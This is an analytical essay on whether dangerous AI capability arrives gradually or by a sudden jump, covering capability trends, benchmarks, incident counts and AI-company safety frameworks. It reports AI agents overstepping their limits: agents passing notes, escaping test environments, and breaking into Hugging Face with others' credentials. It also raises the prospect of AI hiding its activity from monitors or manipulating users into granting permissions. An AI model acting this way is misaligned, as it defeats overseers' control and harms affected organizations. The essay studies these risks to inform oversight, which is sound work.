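The evidence published up to late 2026 fits a gradual build-up slightly better than a jump, but most of it fits both. People who expect a jump usually agree that AI will improve fairly steadily before the jump, so a few more years of steady progress would barely count against their view. Five kinds of evidence could better distinguish the two views.

| Evidence | What accumulation predicts | What a jump predicts |
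|---|---|---|
| Departures from trend | New models land near the trend, or the trend gets steeper | One model lands years above it |
| Choice of measure | Sudden rises on one measure look smooth on a finer one | The rise is sudden on every good measure |
| Combinations of parts | Parts do more together than their separate effects add up to | A new model does nearly as well with old software and permissions |
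| Incidents | Small and medium failures become more common first | Little happens, and then something very serious |
| Use inside AI companies | Agents take over one kind of work after another | Agents go from assistants to replacements within months |

### Departures from trend

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represents, minus the years it actually took. Suppose a record that had been rising by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine reaches 800. At the previous rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of more than ten years substantial and one of more than 100 years large.

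AI Impacts applied the method to 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty trends had at least one substantial discontinuity, and twelve had a large one that clearly broke with the earlier pattern. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 put the speed of messages about 2,000 years ahead of trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy in a given weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. Some famous breakthroughs didn't qualify. Penicillin caused no ten-year discontinuity in US deaths from syphilis, and AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, caused none in the share of images that programs got wrong.

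The size of a jump depends on the curve that researchers draw through the earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. On a hyperbola, which steepens faster, it was only 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on how size is measured. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* notes that world output over the last 10,000 years also fits a hyperbola, so someone who assumed exponential growth could easily mistake acceleration for a jump.

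Ten years ahead of trend is a reasonable bar for ships but far too high for AI. A model that is m months ahead of a trend with a doubling time of d months is at 2^(m/d) times the trend value. With a four-month doubling time, seven months ahead means 3.4 times the trend value, two years means 64 times, and ten years means about a billion times. A model could be extremely dangerous at a far smaller multiple.

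The best-known trend in AI is METR's time horizon series. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Trends measured from later starting dates have shorter doubling times, so progress has probably sped up. How much is less clear, because the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth when METR revised its estimates, even though the AI models hadn't changed. METR lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. It also had measurements of how long people took for only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

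A single new model provides little evidence when the error bars are this wide. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, and on the trend since 2023 it should have reached about 8 hours. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, two and a half months ahead of the trend. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if Opus 4.5's figure were exact, Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from two and a half months behind the trend to 13 months ahead of it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, that already seemed much too low.

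The time-horizon scale may exaggerate part of the acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR put GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at about 5 minutes, so the trend since 2024 begins in the range where gains come more easily. This effect can't explain why growth stayed fast once models had passed 30 minutes.

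Whether a model appears to jump ahead of the trend can also depend on the success rate required. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6 broke with the trend at 50% success but lay almost exactly on the line through earlier models at 80%. A real jump in ability should probably show up at both levels. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure, which will make a jump harder to spot.

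The best candidate for a jump so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index doesn't double at regular intervals as time horizons do, but on a measure that doubled every four months, a lead of 3 to 13 months would be 1.7 to 9.5 times the trend value.

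The lead was in exploiting known flaws, which means writing code that uses them to break into a system. Epoch AI couldn't establish a similar lead in finding flaws. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field where AI was already improving rapidly. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz attributes the lead largely to size. In his view, Mythos was about as capable as one would expect from such a large model, and the break with the trend was Anthropic's renewed ability to build bigger models.

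If that is right, the closest thing to a jump in the record came from doing more of the same, without a new algorithm or other missing piece. It was also much smaller than the jump Byrnes and Yudkowsky expect, which would amount to years of progress. But seven months was enough for Anthropic to think the model too dangerous for general release, so a modest departure from trend can matter a great deal.

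Progress can continue at the old rate from a higher level after a jump, whereas an acceleration keeps widening the gap between the old trend and the new models. A jump and an acceleration can also happen together. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend, according to AI Impacts, and yearly gains then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80%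 of it to AI assistance.

The forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph and read it differently, suspecting a substantial jump with Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). METR's analysis counts against a jump with no faster progress afterward, but there are so few models that both readings fit. A steepening trend isn't necessarily reassuring either, because if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, as Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

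### Choice of measure

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which smaller language models scored about as well as random guessing, while larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

The next year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring had created much of the suddenness. Many of the tests gave no credit for an answer that was nearly right. On such tests the chances of getting each part right multiply, as they do on a task with many steps, so a model that goes from 60% to 95% on each digit of a five-digit answer goes from 8% to 77% on the whole answer. When they rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many characters were wrong, the sudden improvement became smooth. They also made ordinary image recognition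 networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsher score.

A sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score can still be dangerous, even when a score with partial credit rises smoothly. A burglar who knows only four digits of a five-digit code doesn't get in. The all-or-nothing score is often the right measure of what an AI system can do to the world now, while the score with partial credit is the better guide to what it will soon be able to do. Gradual accumulation predicts that results will rise sharply while the ingredients behind them improve smoothly. If a jump is real, the ingredients should improve suddenly too.

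ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that ARC Prize announced on March 25, 2026, provides a recent test. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. People can solve all of the games. An agent scores higher if it solves them in fewer actions. The table gives record scores on the standard setup, along with the odds (the score divided by the difference between it and 100%).

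| Model | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, March 2026 | Under 1% | Under 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, around June | 1.5% | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 2.4 |

The 1.5% comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and the next two scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize for the last score.

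Someone who compared only March with November would see a jump. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change", and its gain over Opus 5 was the biggest in percentage points. But Astra multiplied the odds by only 3.9, compared with 5.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and then 5.1 for Opus 5. This is the same S-curve as in chess. The comparison is rough, because the score isn't a simple success rate and the models didn't come out at regular intervals. Still, several large steps in a row suggest very fast progress more than they suggest a single leap.

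Scores also depend on the setup. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while an adapted one keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapted setup, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. With the standard setup, the same model scores just over two thirds.

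Another measure shows much slower progress. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested models that had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that frontier models can answer at that success rate has doubled about once a year since 2019 (every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691). Most of the gains since GPT-4 came from written reasoning. A sudden rise in what models can do without written reasoning would be worrying, because people who monitor that reasoning could miss the change.

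Benchmarks can hide a jump in capability as well as create the appearance of one. Some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI attributes partly to both models already scoring near the top of several tests. Newer tests are reaching their limits too. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so ExploitBench can't measure any further improvement.

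A broad sample of tasks is harder to distort than one benchmark. *AI Scales Cyberattacks Rapidly, Boosts Startups 1.9x* summarizes an MIT study in which workers made 17,000 evaluations of AI on about 3,000 work tasks. The study found that AI was improving across many jobs at once, like a "rising tide" rather than "crashing waves", which favors gradual progress. But the summary also reports that models succeeded half the time at week-long tasks by the third quarter of 2025, while METR's estimates for that year's models were a few hours. This gap suggests that the workers judged the output much more leniently than METR does.

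### Combinations of parts

To find out whether two additions depend on each other, researchers have to run a factorial experiment, which tests all four combinations (neither addition, each one alone, and both). The invented example below gives an agent's success rate in each case.

| | No tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 20% | 35% |
| Memory | 30% | 70% |

Memory alone adds 10 points and tools alone add 15. If the effects simply added up, the agent with both would succeed 45% of the time. It succeeds 70% of the time, and the extra 25 points are the *interaction*:

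70 − 30 − 35 + 20 = 25.

Many published ablations add parts in one fixed order, which leaves one of the four combinations untested. A team that added memory first would see 20%, 30% and 70%, and would credit tools with 40 points. A team that added tools first would see 20%, 35% and 70%, and would credit memory with 35. Neither team could calculate the interaction. For the first team, it would be 25 points if tools alone gave 35%, zero if they gave 60%, and minus 20 if they gave 80%.

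Small interactions take many runs to measure because the errors in all four cells add up. With 100 independent runs per cell, the interaction in this example would have a 95% margin of about plus or minus 18 points, just narrow enough to establish that it is above zero. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,240 runs per cell, or nearly 5,000 altogether. Testing every combination of five additions would require 32 cells instead of four.

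ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at every combination of six levels of reasoning effort and two setups. The four corners of the resulting table are the lowest and highest effort levels in each setup.

| | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort added 45 points on the standard setup and almost nothing on the adapted one, which gives an interaction of about minus 45. Each improvement made the other less necessary. Some of this was unavoidable, because a score can't go above 100%. The full table also shows that, oddly, Astra did twice as well on the standard setup with no reasoning effort (35.2%) as with low effort, so we should be cautious about small differences.

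Testing an older and a newer model, each in both an older and a newer setup, bears more directly on the dispute. If the newer model does nearly as well in the older setup, the progress came from the model. If it needs the newer setup, the model and setup matter together. Figures from The Decoder and ARC Prize roughly cover these four combinations.

| | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves |
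|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The newer model alone added 55 points, and the better setup alone added about 31. The interaction was only about 5 points, so the two effects were nearly additive, and the model accounted for most of the gain.

Measured in odds, though, the same results show a strong interaction. The better setup multiplied Sol's odds by about 7, and switching to Astra multiplied them by about 20. If the two effects had multiplied, Astra in the better setup would have scored about 92%, or 12 to 1, but it reached about 70 to 1. Both calculations are correct, so researchers need to decide before the experiment which scale matters for the danger they are studying. Also, OpenAI itself ran Sol's test with the better setup, and its conditions may not have matched ARC Prize's.

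None of this involves permissions, which the accumulation argument depends on as much as on memory or tools. A better experiment would put agents in a simulated company, with staff trying to stop them, and test all eight combinations of an older or newer model, a basic or full harness, and permission to read only or to act as well. The accumulation hypothesis predicts that the most serious failures would cluster where the newer model has both the full harness and permission to act. The hypothesis of a sudden jump in capability predicts that a sufficiently advanced model would cause such failures even with the basic harness and read-only access, perhaps by obtaining permission to act for itself.

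### Incidents

If AI systems gain capability and access gradually, and misbehave along the way, people should see small failures before medium ones. So far, the record looks more like this than like an absence of failures. Agents at OpenAI were passing each other notes in May 2026, and in July they broke into Hugging Face. California has since sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped testing environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

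A count like this can go up even if agents behave no worse than before, because it depends on three things:

reported incidents = work done by agents × failures per unit of work × share of failures reported.

Between mid-August and November, OpenAI's research staff went from 3.1 agent workdays per human workday to 5.7. If the number of staff stayed the same, agents did 1.8 times as much work. If OpenAI also began reporting twice as large a share of failures, the number of reported failures would rise to 3.7 times its earlier level with no change in failures per agent workday. Reporting probably did improve, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes how the company expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in.

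Software flaws are a similar case. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview came out. Epoch AI points out that spending on finding flaws had also surged, with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so earlier models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, a heavily audited program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

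If reported cases are rising only because reporting has improved, most of the new cases should be minor, since serious failures are hard to miss even with poor monitoring. If agents are becoming more dangerous, serious cases should increase as well. A company that has kept its old records could also run its current monitors over them and count what they would have caught. That would be cheap and much more informative than a list of incidents.

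An absence of reported incidents would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that agents behave well, that they hide what they do, or that companies don't publish what they find. The incidents of 2026 fit accumulation well, but they don't rule out a jump. Byrnes expects the dangerous system to use a different algorithm from today's language models, so he could accept all these incidents as real and still think they have little to do with the main risk.

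### Use inside AI companies

Records of ordinary work avoid some of the problems with benchmarks. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes reports these estimates.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

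These figures give a rough rate of progress. In both March and October, success was 10 or 11 points lower on the longer tasks, which take about twice as long. Success rose by 22 or 23 points between those months, about twice that gap. So the length of task that agents could handle roughly quadrupled in seven months, doubling about every three and a half months, which is close to METR's recent trend.

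Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concluded from the same report that AI performance on real work lags far behind performance on benchmarks. For September, an extrapolation from benchmarks gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure was about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the same models, the ratio was 33. Naam also found that the internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than influential forecasts had predicted.

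The two results are compatible if agents became able to attempt much longer tasks without becoming very reliable on short ones. The low level is also unsurprising, since METR notes that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole than when a program scores it. The pace of change matters more than the level for the dispute over jumps. A takeover might require long chains of reliable work. If so, the 80% figure is more relevant, and it gives some reason to expect a slower approach.

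OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. That alone could produce a rise of this size. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. If those rates stayed constant and these were the only two kinds of work, increasing monitoring from 20% to 60% of the tasks would raise overall success from 36% to 57%, almost as much as the real increase. The bias could also go the other way if researchers came to trust their agents more and gave them harder work.

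Figures from two months can't show whether progress came steadily or all at once. It would look like a jump if most of the increase had happened in the weeks after one new model became available inside the company. OpenAI's September report is some evidence against a jump, because success had already been rising at several task lengths between January and July. Publishing monthly figures for a fixed mix of tasks would show which it was.

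The most useful evidence may be how quickly AI improves at the kinds of work it does worst. If progress is gradual, agents should remain better at some kinds of work than others for some time, because developers improve one kind and then another. A discovery that gave AI general ability should quickly bring its worst categories up to the level of its best. In late 2026 the gap was still large. In the September report, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did.

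### The result that would matter most

Many of these observations should hardly change anyone's mind. Fast progress on ARC-AGI-3, a steeper trend in time horizons and the doubling of OpenAI's success rate fit both rapid accumulation and the early part of a run-up to a jump. The absence of a jump so far is only weak evidence against one. Suppose people who believe in jumps give one a 20% chance each year, and people who believe in accumulation give it 2%. An undecided person who starts at 50% should move only to 55% in favor of accumulation after one year without a jump, and to 73% after five. A single clear jump would move the same person from 50% to 91% in favor of the other view.

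The most informative single result would be a new model scoring at least two years ahead of trend with an old harness and old permissions. It would have to do so on several tests that other models hadn't already maxed out, including some with partial credit. Evaluators would also need to check that the company hadn't held the model back for a year or spent vastly more on training it. Accumulation makes such a result very unlikely, because only the model would have changed. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, on one kind of ability, and its size may explain much of that lead.

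The best evidence for accumulation would be an old model that became able to do something dangerous purely because people had added memory, tools and permissions, when none of these was enough alone. This would confirm that the route exists, but it would shift an undecided reader less, because someone could accept it completely and still expect a jump to come first. Researchers could look for this evidence now, with models they already understand, whereas they can't test for a jump until the model that makes it exists.

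## Would a gradual build-up leave time to stop it?

A gradual build-up would probably leave more time than a sudden jump, but that time is useful only if someone tracks the total capabilities and access and has the authority to act. Existing rules cover part of this. The large AI companies test their strongest models regularly, and the European Union's code of practice counts access to new tools as a possible reason for a new assessment. But companies mostly judge for themselves whether a change is big enough to matter, and the warning period can be short. In 2026, agents at OpenAI went from their first message on a shared board to a serious break-in in two months.

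### Capability is not power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known hopeful case in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match or outperform people at many kinds of tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor define *capability* as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly and *power* as the ability to change the environment. Capability is a property of the system, but its power depends on what people let it do.

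Narayanan and Kapoor cite a description of "powerful AI" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an example of people confusing capability with power. The description begins with abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems. It then moves on to taking actions on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments, which an AI system can do only if somebody connects it to the world. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that human control is feasible at any level of capability, because people can always keep AI as a tool.

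Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganize. Businesses have strong reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, as the history of self-driving cars suggests, and regulation can strengthen those reasons. Society will also refuse to let AI do some kinds of work. For example, an AI system can't replace a medical researcher unless people allow it to run large experiments on patients, and Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that people won't.

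This is a good argument against the idea that everything changes on the day a company announces AGI. It is less convincing against gradual accumulation, because it depends on people deciding to grant AI systems power. If people grant that power one permission at a time, they may never consider whether to grant all of it. An AI system may also take power that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did when they used other people's credentials to break into Hugging Face.

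AI has also spread much faster inside AI companies than in the wider economy. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, whereas nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would do little to delay a takeover that began in an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about AI improving itself without limit, and want early warning systems for it.

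### Warning shots

A *warning shot* is a failure that does limited damage but is alarming enough to make people act. If AI systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, people can learn from the small failures.

Suppose small failures are r times as common as disasters, and each failure is independent of the others. On average, r small failures will occur before the first disaster, and the chance that a disaster comes without any warning is

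1 / (r + 1).

If warnings were 20 times as common as disasters (r = 20), people would get 20 warnings on average before the first disaster, and a disaster would come before any warning about 5% of the time. The ratio might fall as AI systems gain more access, because a mistake by an agent with a large budget can do more harm than the same mistake by an agent that only drafts emails.

There is some evidence that companies respond to warnings. On August 18, 2026, five weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced better security for its research environments and wider monitoring of its models' reasoning. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. That is a real burden for a company short of computing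 power. But the break-in was only one of OpenAI's two stated reasons. The other was early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking.

People can also explain a warning away. Stix and colleagues point out that without a clear definition of loss of control, officials may overlook real warning shots, while others may raise false alarms over minor events and make the whole danger seem imaginary. They propose three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

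Even with these definitions, people can disagree about how to classify a real case. Pistillo and colleagues, from the same organization, describe the incidents of 2026 as the first series of real-world cases of bounded loss of control. A skeptic could argue that the Hugging Face break-in was only a deviation, because it did no great damage and ended when OpenAI shut down the evaluation.

A company may also learn too narrow a lesson from a failure and fix only that one, which repeats the mistake of judging each permission separately. After OpenAI repaired its software store in July, agents were back on the internet the day after testing resumed.

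### A few months may be all there is

As people come to depend on AI, they lose more by stopping the build-up. OpenAI can accept a 20% overhead for monitoring, but turning off agents that supply several workdays of effort for each human workday would be a much larger loss, even if many of those workdays are wasted. A late warning therefore has to be much more alarming than an early one to get the same response.

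On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks and quotes Amodei as saying that it could be extended in January. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by just over a quarter in six weeks. A delay of this kind is long enough for engineers to finish particular safeguards but too short for a legislature to pass a law. Because the pause applies to general release, it need not slow the use of new models inside the company.

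In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for slowing AI development rather than stopping or pausing it, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants legislation to include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators working inside companies. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and govern the overall pace of development.

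A company that slows down alone gains only as much time as its lead over its rivals. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and they argued that no country could hold a lasting lead. Short leads make it less likely that one AI system could dominate all the others, but they also mean that a rival might catch up within a year if the leading company stopped.

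Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reflects this problem. Anthropic promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case for safety. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Earlier versions committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever others did. Anthropic dropped that commitment because it thought pausing alone could let the least careful developers take the lead.

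### What triggers a new assessment?

Anthropic's policy is one of five sets of rules that could catch a build-up. The others are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version), the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026.

| Rules | Regular schedule | What else triggers an assessment or report |
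|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months | A public model significantly more capable than any already analyzed, or an internal model that poses significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI | Tests before each major deployment | A much more capable agent, or a change in deployment that makes the old assessment unreliable |
| Google DeepMind | Regular tests of its most powerful models | A model with an exceptional increase in capability |
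| EU Code | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A material change in the model's capabilities, tools or uses, or a serious incident |
| SB 53 | A yearly review of the company's framework, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | A new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one |

The EU Code deals with added tools most directly. Companies that sign it agree to update their assessment if additional tools, further training or new uses materially undermine the reasons for considering a model acceptably safe. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model in the EU. Signatories also agree to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which can include giving a model new affordances.

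SB 53 leaves more to the company. Each large developer has to publish how it decides that a model is "substantially modified", so one company could count a new set of tools as a substantial modification while another did not. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a running total that includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. Giving a model an email account uses no training compute, so it doesn't add to that total.

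Anthropic's triggers differ for public and internal models. For a public model, the company compares capability with that of every model it has already analyzed, so small improvements can add up to a trigger unless Anthropic publishes a new analysis after each one. For an internal model, it compares risk, so wider access could be enough even if the model hasn't changed. Access is also an explicit part of one of its danger thresholds, which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. However, if Anthropic gave an existing public model new permissions, the first full look at the result might come in the next regular report.

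The October 2024 version of the policy called for a new assessment once six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated since the last one. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure the improvements themselves. The current policy replaces that rule with regular reports on all of Anthropic's public models and its riskiest internal ones. These reports must assess overall risk, which is closer to judging the accumulated total.

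Almost every trigger depends on a word such as "material", "significant" or "exceptional", and the company usually decides whether that word applies. Outsiders have limited power to challenge the decision. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar. It must also get a review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one, but that review can be private. At OpenAI, a safety group makes recommendations that the leaders can reject. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of which actions the framework demands and which it only encourages or allows.

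A framework can influence a company without guaranteeing anything. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its Critical threshold for hacking and would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI would have been unlikely to announce this if it wanted to ignore its own rules.

A company could follow every rule and still report a build-up too late. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face two months after their first shared message, so even with reports every three months, both events could happen between one report and the next.

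### Ten changes of 8%

Suppose a company gives the last fully reviewed version of its AI system a score of 100 for capability and access together. It orders a full review whenever a change raises the score by more than 10% over the previous version. It then makes ten changes, each of which raises the score by 8%. None of them needs a review, but the final score is

100 × 1.08^10 = 216.

The company could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one that had a full review. The score would be 108 after one change and 117 after two, so the second change would trigger a review before anyone could use it.

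| When a full review is required | Reviews in ten changes | Largest unreviewed increase in use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% above the previous version | 0 | 116% |
| 10% above the last reviewed version | 5 | 8% |
| 25% above the last reviewed version | 3 | 17% |
| 50% above the last reviewed version | 1 | 47% |

This works only if the reviewers judge the whole system. If they judge each increase separately, first from 100 to 117, then from 117 to 136, they could approve all five steps and still end up at 216. Reviewers therefore need an upper limit that doesn't move with each approval.

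If a full review takes six weeks, five reviews add 30 weeks to the work, three add 18 and one adds six, so a company racing its competitors will want a rule that requires as few reviews as it can justify.

Reviewers would also find nothing wrong most of the time. If the danger began at a score of 1,000, the company would reach that score after 30 changes of 8%. Under the strictest rule in the table, it would have held 15 reviews by then, and the system would have been acceptable at the first 14. By the fifteenth, the reviewers might be approving changes out of habit.

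Measurement errors cause further false alarms. Suppose the company knows the baseline exactly, but each new score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. A change that does nothing would then have a 2.3% chance of appearing to exceed the 10% limit, and ten such changes would have about a 21% chance of causing at least one needless review. Real measurements can be far noisier. A 10% limit on METR's time horizons, for example, would be useless.

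Running a quick automatic test after every change, and a full review only when the total score has risen by about 25%, would reduce the delay. This would still miss dangerous combinations in which the last permission barely raises the score, such as when an assistant that already reads private files is allowed to send email. A company therefore also needs a list of dangerous combinations.

### Safety buffers

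In 2023 Davidson and colleagues suggested starting protections at a lower level of capability than the one believed to be dangerous. They proposed this *safety buffer* because many people can cheaply improve a model after its developer has tested it.

The buffer has to cover all the growth that could happen before the next assessment. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months and assessments come every six months, that length could grow 2.8-fold between assessments. Protections would then have to begin at about a third of the dangerous level, and lower still if users could also add better tools.

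How much lower is hard to know, because the effect of an improvement depends on the task and on what people combine it with. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, training a model on carefully cleaned scientific text raised its science test scores about as much as using five times the training compute would have. On math tests, the equivalent was more than 67 times the compute. Researchers then had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer. Together, the two methods were worth at least six times the compute on the science tests and more than 2,000 times on the math tests. A buffer based on the science results would have been much too small for math.

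Companies already use buffers of this kind. Google DeepMind sets alert levels meant to flag when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that the software around a model keeps improving. It therefore treats a single set of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, and sometimes assumes that a model has crossed a threshold because it can't rule this out.

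In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent, which could act on a user's behalf, could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it was taking a precautionary approach anyway. OpenAI also sets some thresholds on the assumption that the model has tools, so they allow for certain additions in advance. Astra met the Critical threshold based on what it could do "with the right tools and access".

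A drawback of a buffer is that it also restricts harmless models. A company will also be tempted to shrink the buffer after several models have entered it without causing trouble.

### Reviewing access

Stix and colleagues recommend reviewing an AI system's *deployment context* (its purpose and surroundings), affordances and permissions, which can be done without knowing how capable the system is.

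Suppose a power company wants an agent to handle its invoices. Reviewers would first ask whether the setting is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to other systems. The agent would be more worrying if it shared a network with the software that controls the grid. Reviewers would then ask whether the agent needs each affordance and what else that affordance would allow. An email account would let the agent send invoices, but also contact strangers or reset passwords.

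Finally, they would apply the principle of *least privilege*, long established in computer security, which gives a system only the permissions its task requires. The agent might be allowed to read messages from suppliers but not the rest of the inbox, and to prepare payments but not make them. Reviewers would also weigh the benefit of each extra permission against the loss of human oversight. Stix and colleagues add that advanced AI systems may one day manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions.

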